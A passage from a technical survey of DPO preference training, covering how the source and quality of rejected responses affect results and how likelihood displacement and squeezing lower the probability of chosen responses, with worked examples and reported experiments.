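The zero-mean property of scores helps to explain this. Suppose the current policy writes k candidates. Together they are ordinary samples from the policy, so their scores average to zero, and the k − 1 candidates left after removing the best must balance it:

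E[ s(random other) ] = −E[ s(best) ] / (k − 1)

Rejecting a random candidate therefore multiplies the first-step gradient of the chosen half by k/(k − 1) without changing its direction. With k = 2, this is the doubling found for two-sample online DPO. With k = 8, the rejected half increases the gradient by only a seventh. On average, best-against-random training starts in the same direction as SFT on the best candidates.

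Using the worst candidate as the rejected response does change the direction, as the earlier three-response example with 25 candidates showed. The table uses the same policy with five candidates and adds the case where the rejected response is chosen at random. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where C is the best answer and A the worst. The pushes on the logits again omit the factor β/2.

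| Response | Chosen half | Rejected half, worst candidate | Rejected half, random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.00 | +0.27 | 0.00 |
| C | +0.47 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Both choices lower A and raise C, which may be why they score about the same on benchmarks. Rejecting the worst candidate also raises B, which is mediocre but rarely comes last. This choice is useful if the model's bad answers are the main concern, but it makes training depend more on how well the scorer ranks the worst candidates.

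### What happens when only the quality of the rejected response changes

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses in each pair separately. They started from the Tulu-3 8B SFT model and collected five responses per prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models. A reward model sorted the five into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. The table gives scores for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, averaged over three random seeds. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

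| Chosen / rejected tier | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
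| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 33.6 to 36.5 when the rejected tier changes, and from 25.8 to 36.5 when the chosen tier changes. Measured by the reward model's scores, a one-point improvement in the chosen response is worth about 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, and a one-point deterioration in the rejected response is worth about 0.55. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the range is 19.2 to 20.9 for changes to the rejected tier and 15.2 to 20.9 for changes to the chosen tier.

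Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response has the main influence on performance, and that performance follows no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse. The second claim is too strong for UltraFeedback, where AlpacaEval 2, MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following precise instructions) all improve at every step from a high-tier to a worst-tier rejected response. Whether the chosen response matters more also depends on the benchmark. Changing either response moves the score by 1.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On IFEval, changing the chosen response moves the score by 1.6 points and changing the rejected response moves it by 1.4.

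Another set of runs separates the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Two of the six datasets combine the chosen responses from one dataset with the rejected responses from another, so some pairs of rows below differ only in their chosen responses or only in their rejected ones.

| Mean reward, chosen | Mean reward, rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
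|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Replacing only the rejected responses with worse ones gained 1.4 points with the better chosen set and 0.8 with the worse one. The first and third rows differ by 4.6 points, and the second row shows that 3.2 of these come from better chosen responses and 1.4 from worse rejected ones. Pan and colleagues attribute the whole 4.6 points to a wider gap at constant chosen quality, but the chosen responses in the first and third rows are not equally good.

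These runs support using a fixed data budget for the chosen responses. They provide less evidence about using the model's own output as the rejected response, because every tier came from stored text.

### Mixing in the model's own responses

The fixed-chosen online run used the same best-tier chosen responses as the stored-tier runs, but sampled its rejected responses from the current model. It scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the run for any stored tier, but scored lower than all of them on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

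Pan and colleagues also replaced 10 or 20 per cent of the stored pairs with pairs containing a response from the SFT model. With best-tier chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10 per cent and 39.2 at 20 per cent. GSM8K rose by more than a point, while TruthfulQA fell by about two. With poor chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4 respectively. The 25.8 baseline matches the run with low-tier chosen responses, but the reward score listed with it matches the medium-tier run. Compared with the medium-tier run, which scored 26.7, the gain is a point or less.

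The improvement can't be credited to better rejected responses, because the procedure can also improve the chosen ones. Before training, the SFT model wrote eight candidates per prompt, and the reward model picked the best. If this candidate beat the stored chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the candidate became the rejected response. The result supports adding a small share of carefully scored samples from the model, but because the rejected responses are themselves good, it doesn't show that the model's ordinary failures work well as rejected responses.

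### Smaller models' mistakes against the student's own

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the model's failures directly and got a result that seems to contradict the tier experiments. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each student was trained first with SFT on 75,752 programming answers by GPT-4o that had passed their unit tests, then with DPO on 24,248 new problems for one epoch with β = 0.1. The chosen responses were verified GPT-4o answers. At each student size, only the rejected responses changed, and all of them failed at least one unit test.

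The smaller sources were unmodified Qwen2.5 models with fewer parameters than the student. The student's own failures came either from the original model of its size or from the student after SFT. DPO also started from the SFT student and used it as the reference model. In both cases the model generated the failures once, before DPO, so this was not online training. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over four sampled answers to each of 5,000 held-out problems.

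| Student | More SFT, no rejected responses | Own failures, before SFT | Own failures, after SFT | Smaller models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, using the smaller model's failures as rejected responses beat using either version of the student's own failures. For the three smaller students, using their own failures was worse than leaving out rejected responses and continuing SFT. The advantage of the smaller model's failures grew with their share of the data. For the 14B student, replacing the original 14B model's failures with those of Llama-3.2-1B raised the success rate.

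| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

The first quarter accounts for more than half of the gain, so a partial switch already helps.

How the smaller sources compare with the student's own failures depends on the measure. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most likely next token, 13 of the 18 smaller sources beat both versions of the student's own failures, three tied with the better version and two did worse. On the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, six did better and nine did worse. The 14B student trained on its own post-SFT failures solved 63.3 per cent of the problems with greedy decoding but averaged 58.2 per cent when sampling. With failures from the 3B model, the figures were 64.3 and 62.6 per cent. The student's own failures seem to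 have made its samples more erratic while doing less damage to its greedy answers. This would fit the earlier finding that stored samples push the policy away from the snapshot that generated them.

The advantage extended beyond the held-out problems. In an average over four other programming benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size, 16 of the 18 smaller sources beat both alternatives. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, 11 of the 14 smaller Qwen sources did so. The three exceptions were all for the 72B student and trailed by at most 0.3 points.

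### Which parts of a smaller model's mistakes matter

Cai and colleagues then took rejected responses from the smaller Qwen model that had worked best for each student and damaged them in stages. First, they assigned each response to a different problem, renaming its main function to fit and keeping it only if it failed the new problem's tests. Next, they shuffled the code tokens in these reassigned responses, which destroyed the syntax and left only the vocabulary. As a final control, they used artificial gibberish of the same length.

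| Student | No rejected responses | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Wrong problem | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected responses added almost nothing for the three larger students. Using answers to the wrong problem still gave between half and all of the gain over further SFT. Most of what these students learned was therefore not how to correct specific mistakes on specific problems. They may have learned to avoid habits common to weak code.

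The differences between neighbouring columns are small. With a success rate near 60 per cent on 5,000 problems, the standard error of one result can be up to about 0.7 points, although comparisons on the same problems are more precise. Shuffled code beat gibberish by only 0.45 to 0.73 points, but it did so for all four students, which is better evidence than any single difference.

For each student, sources whose rejected responses had a lower average log-probability per token under the reference model tended to give better results, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Because these correlations rest on only five to eight sources per student, a further experiment with the 14B student compared responses from the same source. Each source wrote eight candidates per problem, from which either mainly the less likely or mainly the more likely ones were selected. A problem was kept only if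 the selected responses passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. The less likely responses gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

Low likelihood therefore helps, but it doesn't explain the difference between the student's own failures and those of smaller models. Three datasets in this experiment have nearly the same average likelihood.

| Source | Selection | Mean log-probability per token | Success rate (%) |
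|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | less likely responses | −0.363 | 59.9 |
| 3B model | none | −0.363 | 62.9 |
| 0.5B model | more likely responses | −0.359 | 62.8 |

When likelihood is equal, training with a smaller model's failures still scores about three points higher than training with the student's own. Someone who can use only the student's own samples should prefer the less likely failures, but shouldn't expect them to work as well as a smaller model's.

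### A linear model of what a source contributes

Cai and colleagues use a simplified model of DPO to relate the source of rejected responses to task performance. In this model, each response has a fixed list of features φ(x, y), and training changes only the vector v of coefficients on those features. If the features are the scores at the start of training, the model agrees with the real network to first order. Training on a pair moves v in the direction φ(chosen) − φ(rejected), so features the two responses share cancel.

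One example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong answer that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on the main point. Another wrong answer finds the largest number but returns zero if that number is negative. Since both this answer and the correct one find the largest number, a model trained on the pair doesn't learn to do that. It only learns to avoid returning zero when the largest number is negative.

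Let û be the direction in which a small change to v most improves performance, and let φ̄₀ be the mean features of some comparison source. The transfer score of a rejected response is

k(x, y) = û · ( φ̄₀(x) − φ(x, y) )

It is positive if replacing a comparison response with y improves the first update. Two quantities describe a source: the average size of its transfer scores, a, and the share c of that total which comes from negative scores. The net transfer is a(1 − 2c). A source with a = 1 and c = 0.2 has a net transfer of 0.6, more than a weaker but wholly helpful source with a = 0.5. After a total step size τ, the performance gain over the comparison source is at least

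(βτ‖u‖/2) · a(1 − 2c) − E

where ‖u‖ measures how steeply performance improves along û, and E is an error term that grows with τ². A positive net transfer therefore guarantees a gain only if training is short enough.

Net transfer is linear in the mixture of sources, which motivated the experiment that varied each source's share. But nobody can observe a or c directly, so the model doesn't predict that a smaller language model will be a better source.

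In one respect the theory even suggests the opposite result. If the comparison source is plain samples from the starting policy, φ̄₀ is zero, and a source helps initially if making its typical responses less likely improves performance. For a single problem, the mean score of the model's wrong answers is the gradient of the log-probability of being wrong. Making those answers less likely should therefore raise accuracy, but the three smaller students did worse with them as rejected responses than with further SFT. The first-step analysis ignores temperature, interference between problems and the staleness of stored samples, any of which could have reversed the effect during the run.

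The size of the gradient does not explain the gap either. Cai and colleagues measured the norm of the mean score of each source's failures for the 14B student on 128 problems. The norm was smallest, at 1.56, for the student's own post-SFT failures. The 1.5B and 7B models' failures had norms of 2.12 and 2.16, slightly below the 2.28 for the original 14B model's failures, yet training on the smaller models' failures produced better students.

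### Pairs in which both responses are weak

The rejected responses discussed so far were paired with strong chosen responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired a weak model's chosen response with a rejected one from an even weaker model, and used these pairs to train a model that was already at least as good as either. They hypothesise that the difference in quality can be enough to improve a model, even if imitating the chosen response would make it worse.

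In one experiment, all responses by models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were removed from UltraFeedback. SFT on the remaining chosen responses reduced that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, whereas DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT reduced the average from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO raised it to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows that DPO can teach a model to use more or less of a feature without teaching it how much to use. The 3B model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

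Geng and colleagues used the same Tulu-3 8B SFT model as Pan and colleagues. They treated the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without a judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average after DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
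| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | 63.0 | several much stronger models |

Preference pairs built from the responses of a 3B model and a 1.5B model were as useful as pairs that rely on 70B models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model also improved the starting model more than SFT on a 72B model's responses did.

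The source of the rejected responses matters here because it sets how much worse they are than the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues trained a model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the trained model worse. In these pairings, the chosen and rejected responses were both much better than the model's own, and both became less likely during training.

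The theoretical explanation uses logistic regression, where a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the true ones. Suppose the student's cosine with the truth is 0.8, and two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would harm the student. But preferring the better teacher's labels pushes it along the difference between the teachers, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the true direction. The student improves if this outweighs the overlap between its own errors and the difference between the teachers' errors:

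(0.3 − 0.1) · (1 − 0.8²) > 0.8 · overlap

The overlap must be below 0.09. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost orthogonal, so most teacher pairs meet this condition, provided training stops before the student also learns the teachers' errors. However, language models trained on similar data may have related errors. In the formula, a rejected teacher that shares the student's errors makes the overlap negative and helps more. The results of Cai and colleagues contradict this intuition.

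### Why the findings seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different sources. In the tier experiments, other models wrote all the rejected responses, and replacing one tier with another changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by at most 2.9 points. In the programming experiments, switching among the smaller sources also changed each student's score only slightly, by 0.8 to 1.1 points. The effect is large only when the comparison includes the student's own failures.

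Earlier SFT on the same teacher's answers probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the programming experiments, the students had already trained on about 76,000 GPT-4o answers, and more SFT on such answers changed their success rate by between −0.2 and +1.6 points. They had little left to learn from the chosen responses, so the rejected responses could decide the outcome. The Tulu model had much more to gain from its chosen responses, and even pairs with low-tier chosen responses doubled its AlpacaEval 2 score.

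The same consideration helps explain the results with weak pairs. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses brought little further benefit once they matched the quality of the model being trained. Pan and colleagues found large benefits from improving them, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, which dilutes such gains.

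A program rejected by a unit test is known to be wrong, whereas a high-tier rejected response may be a good answer paired with a better one. But all the failures in the programming experiments were selected by unit tests, so this difference cannot explain why the smaller models' failures worked better. A more plausible reason is that a strong student's wrong program is mostly correct code, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole program.

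The reselection experiment shows that likelihood under the reference model also contributes, but less. No published experiment seems to vary these factors one at a time. The most informative test would repeat the programming comparison with students that had not yet learned from the teacher, and would renew the rejected responses during training.

### Matching the source to the run

| Situation | Choice the evidence supports | Main risk |
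|---|---|---|
| Limited budget for data, open-ended tasks | Improve the chosen responses first, then take clearly worse rejected ones from stored data | The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark |
| Student already trained on the teacher, answers checkable | Verified failures from a smaller model | The advantage may vanish if only one of several attempts has to succeed |
| No responses better than the model's own | A model of similar strength over a weaker one from the same family | Extrapolating a superficial difference, such as formatting |
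| Several scored candidates per prompt already available | The worst candidate to discourage bad answers, a random one to stay close to SFT on the best | Errors in the scorer's lowest rankings |
| Limiting drift from the reference model | Plain samples from the current model at every step | High cost for an effect that starts at zero |
| Only stored samples from the student available | The less likely failures, or a small share of scored samples mixed into other data | Results worse than plain SFT |

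Superficial differences are also a risk when responses come from a mixture of sources. If the chosen responses come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the trained model can lower the DPO loss by learning to tell the two models' styles apart. Cai and colleagues cite work on safety training in which training on pairs from several models led to shortcuts of this kind. Comparing the length and formatting of the chosen and rejected responses before training is a quick way to check for such differences.

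Trying a smaller model as the source also takes little compute. In a timing test by Cai and colleagues, the 3B model took 0.64 H100 hours to write eight candidates for each of the 24,248 problems, compared with 2.37 for the 14B model. The 0.5B model took longer than the 3B model, at 1.22 hours, partly because its answers were much longer.

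## Watching for falling probabilities of the chosen responses

Preference training can push the average log-probability of the chosen responses below its starting value, even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be just as good or much worse, and neither the loss nor the margin shows which.

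DPO allows the probability of a chosen response to fall because its loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) mapped the loss for a chosen response with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. The loss approached its minimum as the rejected response's probability approached zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability. The chosen log-ratio in this example cannot exceed log(1/0.4), about 0.92, while the rejected log-ratio has no lower limit, so a large margin has to come mostly from lowering the rejected response's probability.

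Cho and colleagues also argue that the rejected response dominates training, because the derivative of the loss with respect to its probability grows as that probability shrinks. This describes the loss surface better than training, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign. How the chosen response's probability changes depends on how the model's parameters link the two log-probabilities.

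### When a step lowers the chosen response

A gradient step on one pair, with learning rate η and pair weight w, changes the parameters by ηβw( s(y_w) − s(y_l) ). To first order, the log-probabilities then change as follows:

change in log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ ηβw ( ‖s(y_w)‖² − s(y_w) · s(y_l) )

change in log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ ηβw ( s(y_w) · s(y_l) − ‖s(y_l)‖² )

The chosen response therefore becomes less likely when

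s(y_w) · s(y_l) > ‖s(y_w)‖²

The margin changes by ηβw‖s(y_w) − s(y_l)‖², which is never negative, so it grows whether or not the chosen response falls.

An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the condition also requires the rejected score to be longer than the chosen one. Scores tend to be long when a response has many tokens or contains tokens to which the model assigns low probability. SFT on the chosen responses makes their tokens more likely and so tends to shorten their scores. This may be why Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a more serious decline when SFT had run for longer before DPO.

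If every response has its own free logit, a single pair can't meet the condition. In that case

‖s(y_w)‖² − s(y_w) · s(y_l) = 1 − π_θ(y_w | x) + π_θ(y_l | x)

which is always positive. The chosen response can fall only if the responses share parameters, as they do in any real network.

For example, suppose a model answers a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and training can change only one parameter, which controls how negative the answer is. Raising the parameter by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "No", adds 2 to that of "Never" and subtracts 1 from that of "Yes". If "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, training lowers the parameter. The table shows the effect of lowering it by 1.

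| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The chosen response, "No", was 6 times as likely as the rejected response, "Never", and is now 16 times as likely, so the preference loss has improved. But the model now usually gives the opposite answer. "No" has a score of 0.5 and "Never" has a score of 1.5, so their inner product is 0.75, three times the squared score of "No" (0.25).

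### Displacement with a single token

Razin and colleagues found the same behaviour in real language models. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

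| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Opposite or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

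When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability mostly went to variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign because the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. When the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability, a shift they call catastrophic.

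Earlier work had attributed the fall in the chosen responses' probabilities to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the initial SFT. But the fall also occurs when training on a single prompt with one-token answers, so neither interference nor length is necessary for it. Results were similar for models that had skipped SFT.

### Similar pairs and the CHES score

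Razin and colleagues start their explanation from the model's last layer. At each position, the network produces a vector called the hidden embedding, which the last layer multiplies by a matrix to get the logits of the next token. For the parameters in that matrix, the inner product of two responses' scores is a sum over all pairs of token positions, one from each response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that compares the model's prediction errors there.

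These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response,

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the inner-product condition, but uses sums of embeddings instead of scores. A high value predicts that training on the pair will lower the probability of its chosen response. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset and no training.

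To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then trained on separate subsets of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in higher-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the decline.

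The score also depends on length. More than 99 per cent of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In many high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a length-normalised version of the score.

They applied it in an experiment on refusals. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, an instruction-tuned model wrote two responses. A judge model preferred refusals to other responses, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts.

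For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The model was trained to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the example of "No" and "Never", and responses that complied with the request became more probable. Training only on pairs of non-refusals had the same effect. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the damage, as did keeping up to 15 per cent, but keeping more did not. A filter this strict suits a narrow safety task better than a general preference dataset, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether it improves general instruction following.

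### Falls that do no harm

A lower average for the chosen responses can also mean that the policy has learned to prefer the best of them. In the three-response example used for the end points, stored rejected responses at β = 0.1 produce a policy that writes C almost every time. The mean log-probability of the chosen responses falls from −1.4 to −6.0 because A and B, which make up 30 per cent of them, have become extremely unlikely. This drop is not a problem if C is the best answer. With fresh rejected responses, the mean instead rises to −0.8.

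Good SFT can even make a fall unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO must always lower the chosen likelihood, because the expected log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence. The argument holds if the chosen responses are distributed exactly like samples from the reference model. Their mean log-ratio is then −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and no policy can make it positive. If a judge instead picks the better of two reference samples, only the average over both responses has to fall:

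mean chosen log-ratio = ½ · mean margin − D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The chosen responses can rise as long as half the mean margin exceeds the divergence.

Displacement is more likely to do harm where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why several groups have found that DPO reduces performance in mathematics. Most responses that closely resemble a correct proof are wrong, whereas a paraphrase of a good summary is usually also good.

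### How lowering an unlikely response affects the others

Training against a rejected response can lower the chosen response's probability even when the two are dissimilar. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability from most other responses to the most likely one.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to three responses, each with its own free logit. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of the third response changes the logits by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, which makes the probabilities about (0.83, 0.14, 0.02). The second response loses probability even though the step did not target it, because its logit rises less than the first's. The table shows the effect of the same step when it targets other responses.

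| Response that the step lowers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Third, twice | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

Lowering the probability of the most likely response raises the probabilities of the other two. Lowering the third response's probability twice illustrates training that keeps using a rejected response after it has become rare. The second step reduces the third response's probability by 0.02 and the second response's by 0.06.

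To first order, an untargeted response y loses probability when

π_θ(y | x) + π_θ(y_l | x) < Σ π_θ(·| x)²

where the sum on the right runs over all responses and equals the chance that two independent samples are identical. It is 0.54 in the example. A policy that concentrates on a few responses makes the right side larger, and an unlikely rejected response makes the left side smaller. The likeliest response other than the rejected one always gains, because its logit rises the most.

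If the chosen and rejected responses belong to the same softmax, the chosen response's half of the gradient cancels the squeezing, which agrees with the result for free logits. But a language model has a separate softmax at every token position, and the two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, the rejected response's half of the gradient acts alone in that response's contexts, and shared parameters carry part of its effect over to the chosen response's contexts.

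Ren and Sutherland tracked response probabilities in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 stored pairs and measured the log-probabilities of various responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, as did those of paraphrases of each. Ren and Sutherland also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in the chosen response, given the preceding part of that response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For comparison, SFT on the chosen responses had raised the log-probability of those responses from −130 to −90.

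The model predicts each of these most likely tokens from the preceding chosen text, not from its own output, so together they may not form a good or even coherent response. The rise in their probabilities shows that the next-token distributions became more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

### What later studies confirm and revise

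In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, trained on a public set of human preferences. Under DPO, the mean log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. The margin between them therefore grew by 14.45, which made the training look successful. The mean log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, more than that of the rejected ones, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85.

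They also tested Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. In the original experiment, after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to one with ordinary SFT in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in 60 per cent. In the replication, unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but the chosen ones fell by 12.20, slightly more than without the remedy. The extra SFT seems to reduce squeezing without protecting the chosen responses.

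Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically where the probability goes when training lowers a response, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that the difference between the model's probabilities and the target label grows fastest in the directions where the loss has the greatest curvature. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the direction of greatest curvature mainly trades the first response against the second, so the second loses probability even when training lowers the third. They assume in their theory that the network's features are fixed and only its last layer changes, but they observed similar curves in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B.

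*ACPO* (2026) reports that, in a vision-language model, the chosen reward (β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability) rose at first and then declined markedly after about step 1,000. It ended near +2, with the rejected reward near −25. The chosen responses were therefore still more likely than under the reference model, and comparing only the start and end of training would have missed the decline.

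*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probabilities of individual chosen responses over four epochs. Of the responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three, so waiting for them to recover would not have helped in that setting.

### Whether fresh rejected samples avoid the problem

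All the runs that showed squeezing in language models used stored responses. Ren and Sutherland argue that rejected responses from the current policy should cause less of it, because they come from regions where the model already places probability. A policy with probabilities (0.83, 0.14, 0.02) would generate the third response only about once in 40 samples, whereas training on a stored dataset can use it in every epoch.

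The zero-mean property of scores makes the argument more precise. For a fixed chosen response and an independent fresh sample,

E[ s(y_w) · s(y_l) ] = s(y_w) · E[ s(y_l) ] = 0

The inner-product condition therefore fails on average at the first step, although individual pairs may meet it. The squeezing from unlikely samples and the opposite effect of likely ones also cancel out.

In fixed-chosen online DPO, this protection extends beyond the first step. In the linear regime, training approximately minimises the SFT loss plus a KL penalty. The penalty starts at zero and cannot be negative, so as long as the sum decreases, the SFT loss stays below its starting value and the chosen responses remain more likely on average than at the start. This argument leaves out the uneven weights of the chosen responses, gradient noise and overly large steps. Still, a sustained fall below the starting level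 points to stale or altered samples, or to a run far outside the linear regime.

Sampling from the model only before training does not give the same protection. In the refusal experiment, both responses came from the model, but Razin and colleagues generated them once and trained on the stored pairs. Choosing the winner at random when both responses were of the same type led to similar results. With random labels, the updates from many fresh pairs would cancel on average, so the damage probably accumulated through repeated training on the same pairs. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new pairs at each step.

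*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a reason why repetition makes the problem worse. Squeezing intensifies as the rejected response becomes less likely, and successful DPO training lowers that response's probability. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but this only partly offsets the effect. At β = 0.1, a pair keeps most of its initial weight at a margin of 8, when the rejected response has already become about 3,000 times less likely relative to the chosen one.

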